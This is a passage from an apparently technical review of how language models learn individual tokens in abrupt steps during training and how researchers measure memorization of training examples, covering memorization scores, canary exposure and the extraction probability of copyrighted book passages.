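Minniti and colleagues produced a clear example with two skills. Each of their 32 composite tasks combines a private bit, used only in that task, with a bit shared by all the tasks. The answer is 0 when both bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only the private bit can predict the answer with certainty when that bit is 0 but only at chance when it is 1, so its average loss is 0.5 bits (using base-2 logarithms). The loss on one task dropped to about this level, stayed there, and then collapsed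 when the network learned the shared bit.

Polygenic tokens make the theory hard to test, because a sharp curve can be explained as a monogenic token and a gradual one as a polygenic token. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it may be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. They also had only one run for each model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

They did look for the predicted power law in the frequencies of the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients. (A token's gradient is the direction of weight change that raises its loss fastest.) Many groups had a recognizable theme, such as incrementing a number. Group size fell with rank, with an exponent of −1.24 compared with the expected −1.08. The uncertainty in the measured exponent is at least 0.2, so the result is consistent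 with the theory but doesn't strongly support it.

### Learning times of single tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for sudden drops in much larger training runs. They treated each token in its context as a separate item, so the word "the" in two sentences counts as two tokens, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to each token's loss:

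$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma\big(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a$ is the position along the training run. The loss starts near $\ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i$, falls by $\Delta_i$ and levels off at $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the point where half the drop has happened, and $\lambda_i$ sets how abrupt the drop is. The middle 80% of the drop takes about $4.4/\lambda_i$ steps. With $\lambda_i = 0.01$ this is 440 steps, a small part of a 100,000-step run.

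The next step is to take the derivative of the loss, with the sign reversed so that it measures how fast the loss is falling. For one token this gives

$$\frac{\Delta_i\lambda_i}{4}\,\text{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)}{2}\right),$$

which is a bump centred on the learning time. Wang and colleagues call it the token's learning pulse. Its area is $\Delta_i$, the total drop. Away from the learning time it is close to zero, so at any point in training, nearly all of the fall in the average comes from tokens that the model is learning around then.

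They then separate the timing of the pulses from their shape. They shift every pulse so that its centre is at zero and average them to get a shared pulse, $g$. The distribution of the learning times is $p(\tau)$, which they call the learning-time spectrum. If the individual pulses are similar enough, the rate at which the average loss falls is

$$L'(a) \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

This operation is a convolution, which places a copy of the shared pulse at every learning time and adds up the copies. When the pulse is narrow compared with the spread of learning times, the result is roughly $p(a)$ times the average drop. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the share of tokens that the model learns per step falls as $a^{-3/2}$, so the average loss falls as $a^{-1/2}$.

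Wang and colleagues applied the method to training steps, the amount of data and model size, using more than 110 training runs in total.

| What varied | Runs | Model size (parameters) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1, plus 2 repeats | 1.5 billion | 300 billion |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion |
| Model size | 60 | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion |

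The text was a mixture of Chinese and English web pages, books, papers, mathematics and code. The largest model and the longest run come from separate experiments, so the results don't cover a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens.

In the last two experiments, "learning time" instead means the amount of data, or the model size, at which the loss on a token falls across separate finished runs. A sharp fall between two model sizes doesn't imply that either model learned the token suddenly during training.

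In all three experiments, the learning-time spectrum had a long tail that was close to a power law, and the convolution closely matched the measured rate at which the average loss fell. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on models with 19 million parameters, using different mixtures of text and different tokenizers. The convolution explained between 95.5% and 98.8% of the variance in the rate.

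For every type of text, the median drop in a token's loss was about 0.8 nats. A drop of that size means the probability of the correct token slightly more than doubled, so a typical "learning event" is much smaller than a switch from not knowing the token to knowing it.

The types differed more in timing. The model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first, and tokens in reasoning problems and code last. It learned common tokens before rare ones, and it learned tokens later if predicting them well required a long context.

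Researchers can't set the difficulty of each token in real text, so Wang and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of length 1 to 10. When all lengths were equally common, the model learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the average loss fell roughly in a straight line instead of following a power law. The shape of the average curve changed with the mixture of difficulties, which supports their explanation.

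### Choosing data by learning time

If the loss falls fastest on tokens that the model is about to learn, training on more text that contains such tokens should help. Wang and colleagues estimated learning times for a billion tokens from a reference run with a 290-million-parameter model. They ranked the training samples by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they resumed training at step 2,000, using high-ranked samples more often and low-ranked ones less often. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data.

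Another experiment updated the mixture during training, using a forecast of how much the loss on each sample would fall. This was about 12% faster. The forecasts modelled the loss on each sample as a power law rather than a sigmoid. A sample contains many tokens, so its loss is an average that may hide abrupt drops on single tokens.

The gains were much larger on the arithmetic task. Wang and colleagues moved 10% of the training data from examples the model had already learned to ones it was due to learn soon. Depending on when they made the change, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The pulses stayed about the same size, but more of them came early.

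This works only if learning times carry over from one run to another. Two arithmetic models trained on different mixtures learned the examples in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.87. This comparison used the 5,955 of 10,000 examples that both models learned during measurement, and the order was less consistent for examples learned later. Learning times are therefore good enough for sorting data into broad groups, but a single run doesn't give a reliable rank for each example.

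The gains show that learning times are useful, but they're weak evidence that learning is abrupt. Choosing samples whose loss is about to fall quickly should help even if the drop isn't abrupt.

### Splitting the loss on one example

Fitting a sigmoid to a token's loss curve gives one learning time, but a polygenic token, which depends on several skills, may have several. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) try to separate them in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* using POLCA, a method that divides the change in each example's loss among different directions of movement in the model's weights. If one direction corresponds to one skill, an abrupt improvement in that skill should show up in that direction's share of the loss change, even when the example's total loss looks smooth.

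The method first calculates the direction in which the average loss curves most at each of a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model). This direction is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each new direction must be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

It then calculates how much of the change in an example's loss came from movement in each direction. Write $L_x$ for the loss on example $x$ and $\theta_t$ for the weights at checkpoint $t$. For direction $b$, the main term is

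$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L_x(\theta_t)\big)\times\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big).$$

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss in direction $b$, and the second is the distance the weights moved in that direction. A small correction accounts for curvature. If the slope is −2.0 and the weights move by 0.1, this direction contributes −0.2 to the change in loss. If another direction contributes +0.15, the example's loss falls by only 0.05. The cancellation described earlier for a dataset can therefore also happen within a single example.

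Adding up these contributions over training gives each example a separate curve for each direction. POLCA discards directions in which the average contribution increased the loss. In each remaining direction, it drops the examples whose loss increased and groups the others by the shape of their curves.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. They tracked 5,000 output digits from 1,250 problems. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered their positions (thousands, hundreds, tens and ones), because the model learned these at visibly different times. But the groups didn't separate digits that needed a carried 1 from digits that didn't. At most 51.4% of the digits in any group needed a carry, which is close to the 45% to 50% of tens and hundreds digits that need one when the inputs are random.

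In one group found by POLCA, 97.3% of the digits needed a carry. The group contained 73.6% of all such digits, excluding those the method had classed as outliers. The loss curves of single examples had therefore hidden the skill of carrying.

However, the comparison somewhat favors POLCA. The 97.3% is the best result from groups in up to 50 directions, whereas there is only one set of ordinary loss curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the grouping settings to perform well on this task. But the next two groups had 94.6% and 90.3%, so the result doesn't depend on a single direction.

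The evidence for sudden changes is weaker. Choosing the directions by curvature made only a modest difference to the carrying result, since random directions produced a group with 90.2% carries. It made a large difference to the number of "hidden breakthroughs", which Kangaslahti and colleagues define as breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. They found these in 35.5% of POLCA's groups, 3.1% of the groups from random directions, and none of the groups from ordinary loss.

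Their definition places a breakthrough where the curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, even if the change is small or gradual, so the percentages don't show how abrupt the changes were. All the examples also share the same weights, so a burst of weight movement in one direction will simultaneously change every loss that slopes in that direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tracked 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could label by parts of speech. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename something, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and rose for similar phrases in lists. Ordinary loss curves showed only a simpler skill, continuing nouns that span several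 tokens.

These labels are less certain than the carrying result because there was no known list of skills to check them against. POLCA also needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, so applying it to a large model would probably require fewer checkpoints and directions that take less compute to find.

### What a sigmoid fit assumes

A sigmoid can fit a steady decline as well as an abrupt one, because its middle section is nearly a straight line when $\lambda_i$ is small enough and $\Delta_i$ is large enough. But it assumes a single main change, so if the loss on a token falls in three stages, the fit still gives one learning time.

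How sudden a change looks also depends on the scale of the step axis. Suppose the loss on a token falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in steps, from step 100 to step 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, this is a gradual decline. On a linear scale, the curve drops steeply at first and then almost flattens, because two-thirds of the fall happens by step 10,000, in the first tenth of training. A sigmoid fit on the linear scale would probably assign the token an early learning time.

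Wang and colleagues argue against gradual curves by comparing the same tokens across three runs. The losses dropped at similar times and with similar shapes, which makes it unlikely that the drops they show are just noise. A stronger test would fit both a sigmoid and a gradual curve to each token's loss and check which better predicts the loss at checkpoints left out of the fit.

The similarity of the pulses is less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues define a pulse as the derivative of a fitted sigmoid, which makes every pulse a symmetric bump. Two such bumps have a cosine similarity (where 1 means an identical shape) above 0.99 even if one is 15% wider. Across the seven types of text they compared, each type's average pulse had a similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average.

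The successful reconstruction has a similar limitation. If the pulses are narrow compared with the spread of learning times, almost any pulse with the right area will reproduce the average curve. The reconstruction therefore supports the claim that the timing of the drops determines the shape of the average, but it is weaker evidence of how abrupt each drop is.

### Noise and smooth task curves

Single-token losses are also noisy. Wang and colleagues let their fits slope upward as well as downward because real curves often aren't steady. The 50 real-text examples they show are ones with a strong signal.

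Noise makes it hard to distinguish a jump from a short decline. Suppose that the loss on a token falls by $\Delta$, and that independent noise with standard deviation $s$ affects each checkpoint. Even if everything else about the curve is known, distinguishing an instant drop from a steady decline over $w$ checkpoints at two standard errors requires

$$w \ge 48\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

If the drop is 0.8 nats and the noise is 0.5, a decline lasting fewer than about 19 checkpoints looks much the same as a jump. Averaging over several runs would reduce the noise, but if the model learns the token at different times in different runs, the average will show a smooth decline even when each run has a jump.

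In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with 18 to 36 checkpoints for each model. They found no sudden change in anything they examined, including six tasks on which accuracy stays low for small models and then rises sharply at a certain size. Accuracy on these tasks improved gradually during training, although with large fluctuations. Some apparent jumps therefore come from comparing finished models of only a few sizes.

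A gradual rise in task accuracy is consistent with sudden changes on single tokens, because accuracy is an average over many questions and can rise gradually even if the model learns each one suddenly. Xia and colleagues also looked at 102,350 individual tokens, but they fitted straight lines to see whether the perplexity was rising, falling or flat, which doesn't show how abrupt a change is. Only about 60% of the tokens fell into one of the three categories, and many of the rest fluctuated too much to classify.

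Xia and colleagues found that after the first tenth of training, perplexity on some tokens rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In larger models, perplexity on the same tokens rose and then fell. These results are hard to reconcile with a theory in which models only add skills, and neither a single learned-or-unlearned switch nor a single sigmoid describes the rise and fall. The researchers found no obvious feature that these tokens had in common.

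They also found that the average loss is a good guide to much of what the models had learned. When OPT models of different sizes had the same validation perplexity, they usually had similar perplexities on the same groups of tokens and similar average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. Models of different sizes changed in much the same way as their validation perplexity fell, though the larger ones reached lower perplexities.

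## Measuring how far a model has memorized one training example

When the loss on a training example falls, the model has become better at predicting it but may not have memorized it, because some examples are easy to predict. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Secret Sharer* that any decent model of English should have a lower loss on "Mary had a little lamb" than on "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

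Reproducing a text word for word doesn't prove memorization either, because a model that has learned arithmetic can complete a sum it has never seen. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) gave small language models the first 32 tokens of 64-token web passages and checked whether they produced the rest exactly. Models trained on a very small set completed every training passage. With larger training sets, the success rate fell but levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never seen. The remaining successes therefore came from generalization.

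To measure memorization, researchers need to know how well the model would have done on the example without training on it. They can retrain without the example, compare the model with a reference model, or insert a random string that no model could predict without having seen it.

### The memorization score

Vitaly Feldman proposed a definition for classifiers in 2019. For a given training method and dataset, the memorization score of example $i$ is

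$$m_i = p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}.$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on the whole dataset gives the example its label. The second is the same probability for a model trained on everything except that example. These are probabilities because training has random elements, such as the initial weights. Here are some made-up values for four kinds of image.

| Image | Correct if trained with it | Correct if trained without it | Score |
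|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat labelled "cat" | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Very unusual cat labelled "cat" | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Typical cat labelled "dog" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Blur that the model can't fit | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first three images all have a low training loss, but only the second and third have high scores. The score doesn't distinguish the unusual cat image from the mislabeled one, since the model has to memorize both.

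Estimating one example's score directly, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, takes around 100 training runs without that example, so a dataset of 50,000 examples would need about five million runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data and used every model to score every example. For each example, they took the share of correct answers among models that had trained on it and subtracted the share among models that hadn't.

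They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Each CIFAR-100 image was in the training data of about 2,800 models and absent from about 1,200. Their error formula gives a typical error of at most about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet. These errors apply to estimates of memorization in models trained on 70% of the data, which may differ from memorization in models trained on all of it. If an image has one near-duplicate in the dataset, about 30% of the models that lack the image also lack the near-duplicate, so its memorization score is probably higher than it would be if only the image were missing.

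### What the high scores contain

High scores were common on CIFAR-100, where 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25, and on ImageNet, where about 32% scored at least 0.3. MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, showed much less memorization. Feldman and Zhang looked at the high-scoring images and found a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with memorization scores of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number of random images. They think removing random images does less harm because most of them are easy and add little. The larger drop suggests that the high-scoring images aren't mostly mistakes, since removing mistakes should do little harm.

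This fits Feldman's long-tail theory. He supposes that the data contain many rare kinds of example, and that a model can't do well on a rare kind without having seen an example of it. The training algorithm can't easily distinguish a rare, correctly labeled image from an outlier or a mislabeled one, so it has to memorize all three to benefit from the rare, correct ones.

To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which training on one memorized image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images, and most of these test images depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images, about 9% of the test set, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

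Some of this benefit is an artifact, because CIFAR-100 has near-duplicate images in its training and test sets. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were similar-looking images from different series.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score measures generalization rather than memorization. Neural networks usually fit nearly all of their training data, so the first term of the score is close to 1, and the score is roughly 1 minus the accuracy on the example when it is held out. The paper instead measures how accurately a network can predict random labels for its training images. On CIFAR-100, this measure had no clear correlation with Feldman's score.

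Feldman's score shows whether a model needed to see an example to get its label right. A network could store a lot of detail about an ordinary cat photo, and the photo could still score near zero because the network would have labeled it correctly without training on it. That stored detail may be what matters for privacy.

### Counterfactual memorization in text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the score to text. They measured the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true preceding text, instead of whether it predicts the correct label. A document's score is this share averaged over models trained with the document, minus the average over models trained without it.

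"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" describes an experiment with three collections of text: news, web pages and English Wikipedia. For each collection, 400 models with about 112 million parameters each were trained on random quarters of about two million documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not.

On the news collection, the models guessed 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training documents and 31.1% in held-out ones, a gap of 0.165. Each document is training text for some models and held-out text for the others, so this ordinary gap between training and test accuracy should be close to the average memorization score. The average hides a wide range of scores. About 85% of the news documents never scored above 0.2 during training. A routine item about new stock options scored 0.04, while an article in capital letters scored 0.65.

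The highest scores went mostly to odd text, such as tables, lists and pages that mix languages, followed by reports of specific events. Documents scored low either because the collection contained many near-copies, which made them easy to predict, or because they were so badly formatted or unusual that even models trained on them couldn't predict them.

Repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a text, but the score almost completely misses this kind of memorization because removing one of many copies changes little. A widely copied book could have a score near zero even if the model can recite it. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with a near-duplicate, the score had a correlation of −0.39 with the number of duplicates.

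These experiments used small models and 60 passes through the data, with overfitting starting at about the fifth, so the scores are probably higher than they would be for models trained on most of their text only once. Zhang and colleagues found that two separate sets of 96 models were enough to produce nearly the same ranking of the documents, but training even 96 copies of a large language model takes too much compute to be practical. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates their definition and proposes an alternative that needs less compute.

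### Bits memorized per example

Morris and colleagues measure memorization using one trained model and one reference model, with no retraining. They start from the link between prediction and compression. If we add up a model's token losses on a text using base-2 logarithms, the total is about the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help. Their estimate of unintended memorization is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with the reference:

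$$\text{mem}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right).$$

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the model being measured, the latter has memorized 50 bits of it. If the model being measured needs 210 bits, the estimate is zero. An easily predicted passage has a low loss under both models, so it doesn't count as memorized.

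The memorization estimate depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a much larger dataset that included the smaller model's training data. If the reference has also memorized part of a passage, the estimate for the smaller model is too low. A reference that hasn't memorized the passage but is a better language model also lowers the estimate.

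Memorization is easier to measure on random data because the best possible prediction is known. In one experiment, each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The amount a model memorized grew with the size of the dataset, then stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached a limit of about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences.

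If this rate also holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, 400 times as many as the largest model used to measure it, the model could memorize at most about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, a realistic amount for a model of that size, this is 0.002 bits per token, or an average of about an eighth of a bit per 64-token passage. But the model could still memorize far more than the average about particular passages. The same capacity could hold 200 bits on each of about 145 million passages, which is only 0.06% of the training text.

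### Canaries and exposure

Carlini and colleagues avoid the need for a reference by inserting a canary, a random string that they generate themselves. One of theirs was "The random number is 281265017". No model has any reason to prefer this number over another unless it has trained on it. After training, they rank every string the canary could have been, from lowest to highest loss. If there are $|\mathcal{R}|$ possible strings, the canary's exposure is

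$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}.$$

There are a billion nine-digit strings, so the highest possible exposure is $\log_2 10^9$, or 29.9.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0 |

In their example, the canary ranked first. Its loss was 14.6 bits, and the next string, which differed by one digit, had a loss of 18.6 bits, so the model assigned the canary about 15 times the probability. Choosing the most likely digit at each step would still have missed the canary, because the most likely first digit was 0. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which tests fine-tuned language models, also ranks codes, because ranking can detect slight memorization when generated text shows none.

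If the model has learned nothing about the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of an exposure of at least $e$ is $2^{-e}$. An exposure of at least 3 happens by chance one time in eight, and an exposure of at least 20 about one time in a million. The median exposure without memorization is 1. An exposure of 0 means that the canary ranked last, although *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, describes it as no memorization.

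Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of computing, so Carlini and colleagues usually calculated losses for a sample, fitted a smooth curve to them, and estimated how many strings would have a lower loss than the canary. This estimate of exposure can exceed the theoretical maximum, which helps distinguish a canary whose loss is only slightly lower than every other string's from one whose loss is much lower. They then tried to recover canaries from models trained to the same accuracy by searching for the string with the lowest loss. With about a billion possible strings, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

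### Why validation loss misses a canary

The validation set doesn't contain the canary, so memorizing it has no direct effect on validation loss, and averaging over the training set hides the effect on training loss. The main experiments used roughly five million characters of financial news. If the loss on the canary's nine digits fell from 30 bits to zero, the average training loss would fall by 0.000006 bits per character.

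To prevent overfitting, developers often stop training when validation loss stops improving, but this doesn't prevent memorization. When Carlini and colleagues trained on 5% of the financial news, test loss reached its minimum at the tenth pass through the data, and exposure peaked at about the same time. The model had memorized the canary while it was still getting better at predicting new text.

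Models with similar test loss can also differ greatly in exposure. Carlini and colleagues inserted a canary five times into Wikipedia text and trained many models on it with different settings. The best model memorized the canary well enough for someone to extract it, while others nearly as good memorized it much less. The correlation between perplexity and exposure was only −0.32, partly because many of the settings produced poor models.

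Exposure also depends on the size of the dataset. "The Secret Sharer" also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which trains on billions of word sequences. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, and very rare canaries had negligible exposure.

Differentially private training defends against memorization by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding noise to the changes. In their tests, it reduced exposure from 31 to between 1 and 3, while test loss rose from 1.17 to between 1.26 and 1.69, depending on the strength of the noise. Auditors now use canaries to check whether such training meets its stated privacy guarantees.

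A canary measures a model's tendency to memorize strings of one type. To learn whether the model has memorized a particular customer's phone number, a developer has to test that number.

### Forgetting after one exposure

A model can also lose what it has memorized. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) paused the training of language models, trained them once on a "special batch" consisting of the whole validation set, and then returned to the normal training data. They tracked each model's perplexity on the special batch and its "memorization", which they define as the share of tokens for which the model's first choice was correct.

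The share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline, but perplexity on the same batch kept rising. They show this for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and report similar trends in their other forgetting experiments.

The two numbers can diverge because the share doesn't measure confidence. Suppose a model's first choice is correct for four tokens out of ten. If the probability it gives each of the other six tokens falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the share stays at 40%, but the average loss rises by 0.97 nats and perplexity grows by a factor of 2.6. Someone who looked only at perplexity would conclude that the model was still forgetting, even though the number of tokens it could recall had stopped falling.

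However, the share is ordinary accuracy, and a model that had never seen the batch would also get many of its tokens right. Tirumala and colleagues found a higher baseline in larger models and interpret this as less forgetting, but it could also be because larger models are better at predicting unfamiliar text. Their repetition experiment is better evidence of lasting memory, because training on the batch several times in a row raised the baseline by about one percentage point. Overfitting could also explain the rise in perplexity, since the models made many passes over the same training text, and overfitting to it would raise perplexity on any other text.

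*Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built for studying memorization, shows a similar pattern for passages that its developers inserted into the training data 256 times. The models' log-likelihood on these passages rose until the insertions ended, then declined. Models that received inserted text only early in training later did worse on tests of it than models that received it late. Measurements on the finished model can therefore miss text that it had memorized earlier.

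### Cheap signals from the training run

Developers who can't afford hundreds of retrained models often use signals from ordinary training.

| Signal | What developers calculate for each example |
|---|---|
| Forgetting events | How many times the model's answer changes from right to wrong |
| Correct count | How many times the model is right, checking once per pass |
| Cumulative loss | The loss averaged over all passes |
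| Error norm | The distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, early in training |
| Gradient norm | The size of the weight change that the example calls for, early in training |
| Consistency score | The share of models that get the example right when it is held out |

Toneva and colleagues introduced forgetting events, in which a model misclassifies a training example it had previously classified correctly. As Feldman and Zhang describe the finding, examples that a model never forgets tend to add little to its accuracy, so counting forgetting events helps find redundant data. The count is less useful for sorting the remaining examples, because a rare image and a mislabelled one can both switch between correct and incorrect as training on other examples changes the weights. The count is also zero for an example the model never gets right, the same as for the easiest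 examples.

The cumulative loss mostly measures how late a model learns an example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes cumulative loss as an efficient proxy for the memorization score. If a model fits an image after two passes out of 100, the average loss across passes is low, and if it takes 80 passes, the average is high. But a high average doesn't show whether the model memorized the image or slowly learned a difficult pattern that also works on new images.

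Paul and colleagues proposed the error norm and gradient norm in 2021 as ways to find examples that developers could drop early in training without losing accuracy. For a prediction $p$ and a label $y$, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, the error norm is $\lVert p - y \rVert_2$. In a two-class problem, it is 0.14 if the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, 0.71 at 0.5, and 1.27 at 0.1. An unusual cat and a dog mislabelled as a cat both have an error norm of 1.27 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, so the error norm can't distinguish them. The gradient norm has the same weakness because both examples produce large gradients.

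The consistency score, from Jiang and colleagues, takes a lot of compute because it requires many models. It is the second term of Feldman and Zhang's estimator, so it is usually close to 1 minus the memorization score. It indicates how well other examples prepare a model for this one, and it is low for rare, ambiguous and mislabelled examples alike. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, reports that the correct count from one training run has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the consistency score, and on this basis treats persistent difficulty during training as a reliable sign of memorization.

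Turn-over dropout gives a memorization score from a single training run. Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) used it in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*. It switches off a different fixed part of the network for each training example, so that part doesn't learn from the example. The score is the loss of this part on the example minus the loss of the part that did learn from it. This is closer to Feldman's definition than the other signals that take little compute, because it compares losses with and without training on the example, although it compares parts of a network rather than whole networks.

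### Finding wrong labels

Per-example loss is useful for finding mislabelled data because models fit wrong labels more slowly than correct ones. Liu and colleagues gave random labels to 20,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and trained a small network. Test accuracy peaked after about 20 passes through the data, when the network had fitted the real labels but had barely started to fit the random ones. At that point, a high training loss is a good sign of a wrong label. It is less reliable by the end of training, when the network may have fitted the wrong labels too. A developer can also measure the loss on each example with models that didn't train on it and so couldn't memorize its label.

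Examples with random labels also had much higher memorization scores than those with real labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that randomly labelled examples behave like extremely difficult ones, which is also why the method makes mistakes. On CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100 but easier, difficult images with their original labels were also slow to learn.

When few labels in a dataset are wrong, a loss threshold can flag more correct labels than wrong ones. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong and another 10,000 examples are unusual but correctly labeled. A threshold that catches 90% of the wrong labels and only 20% of the unusual examples flags 1,800 wrong labels and 2,000 correct ones.

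Deleting every example above the threshold would throw away useful data. When Liu and colleagues trained only on difficult CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on easy ones improved substantially, but training only on easy images hardly helped with difficult ones. The ImageNet result also supports keeping difficult images, since removing the high-scoring images hurt more than removing random ones. It's safer to use the loss to decide which labels a person should check first.

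### Recent tests of the cheap signals

The evidence on how well these signals track memorization is mixed. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses two kinds of proxy, one based on how quickly and reliably a model learns an example and the other on loss curvature. It cites a 2024 study by Zhao and Triantafillou that found that both kinds correlate highly with memorization scores.

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) found much weaker relationships. It compared leave-one-out scores for 150 random CIFAR-100 images with several proxies. Feldman and Zhang's subsampling estimator had a correlation of 0.76 with the leave-one-out scores, and the other proxies did much worse. The leave-one-out scores came from single training runs, and the paper warns that they could be biased. They were probably also very noisy, which would lower every correlation but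 doesn't explain why the subsampling estimator did so much better than the rest.

Feldman and Zhang tested a faster method and reported that it failed. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times as fast, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, so models whose subsets left out an image still had information about it.

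Even a high correlation may not be enough, because a correlation also summarizes the whole dataset. If a proxy ranked every example correctly but reversed the order of the top 1%, its rank correlation with the true scores would be 0.999998. A developer who wants to sort a dataset into easy and difficult parts can probably rely on a proxy with a correlation of 0.85. If the goal is to find the hundred most memorized records, a better test of the proxy is how many of its top hundred are also in the top hundred by retraining.

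## Verbatim recall of books and the average extraction rate

Researchers who prompt a language model with the start of training passages, as Morris and colleagues did, usually report the average extraction rate, which is the share of sampled passages that the model completes exactly. This rate tends to be low. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured extraction separately for each book and found that one model with a low average had memorized a few books almost completely.

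### The probability of a passage

The standard test splits a 100-token training passage into a 50-token prefix, used as the prompt, and a 50-token suffix. The model continues the prefix with the most probable token at each step and passes only if its output matches the suffix exactly. But software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt may produce the suffix on some tries and not on others.

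Cooper and colleagues therefore use a measure that Hayes and colleagues had introduced, the probability of producing the exact suffix on one try. If $\ell_t$ is the loss on the $t$-th token of the suffix, given the true text before it, the extraction probability is

$$p = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{50} \ell_t\right).$$

These losses depend on the decoding scheme, the rule for picking tokens. The scheme here keeps the 40 most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one. Rescaling makes the loss slightly lower than the ordinary token loss, but a token outside the top 40 has zero probability and therefore infinite loss. Calculating $p$ requires one pass through the passage and, unlike calculating a memorization score, no retraining.

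Cooper and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand tries. The total loss on the suffix is then at most 6.91 nats, an average of 0.138 per token.

| Average token loss (nats) | Probability per token (geometric mean) | Probability of the whole suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 98.6% | 50% |
| 0.092 | 91.2% | 1% |
| 0.105 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.138 | 87.1% | 0.1% |
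| 0.693 | 50% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
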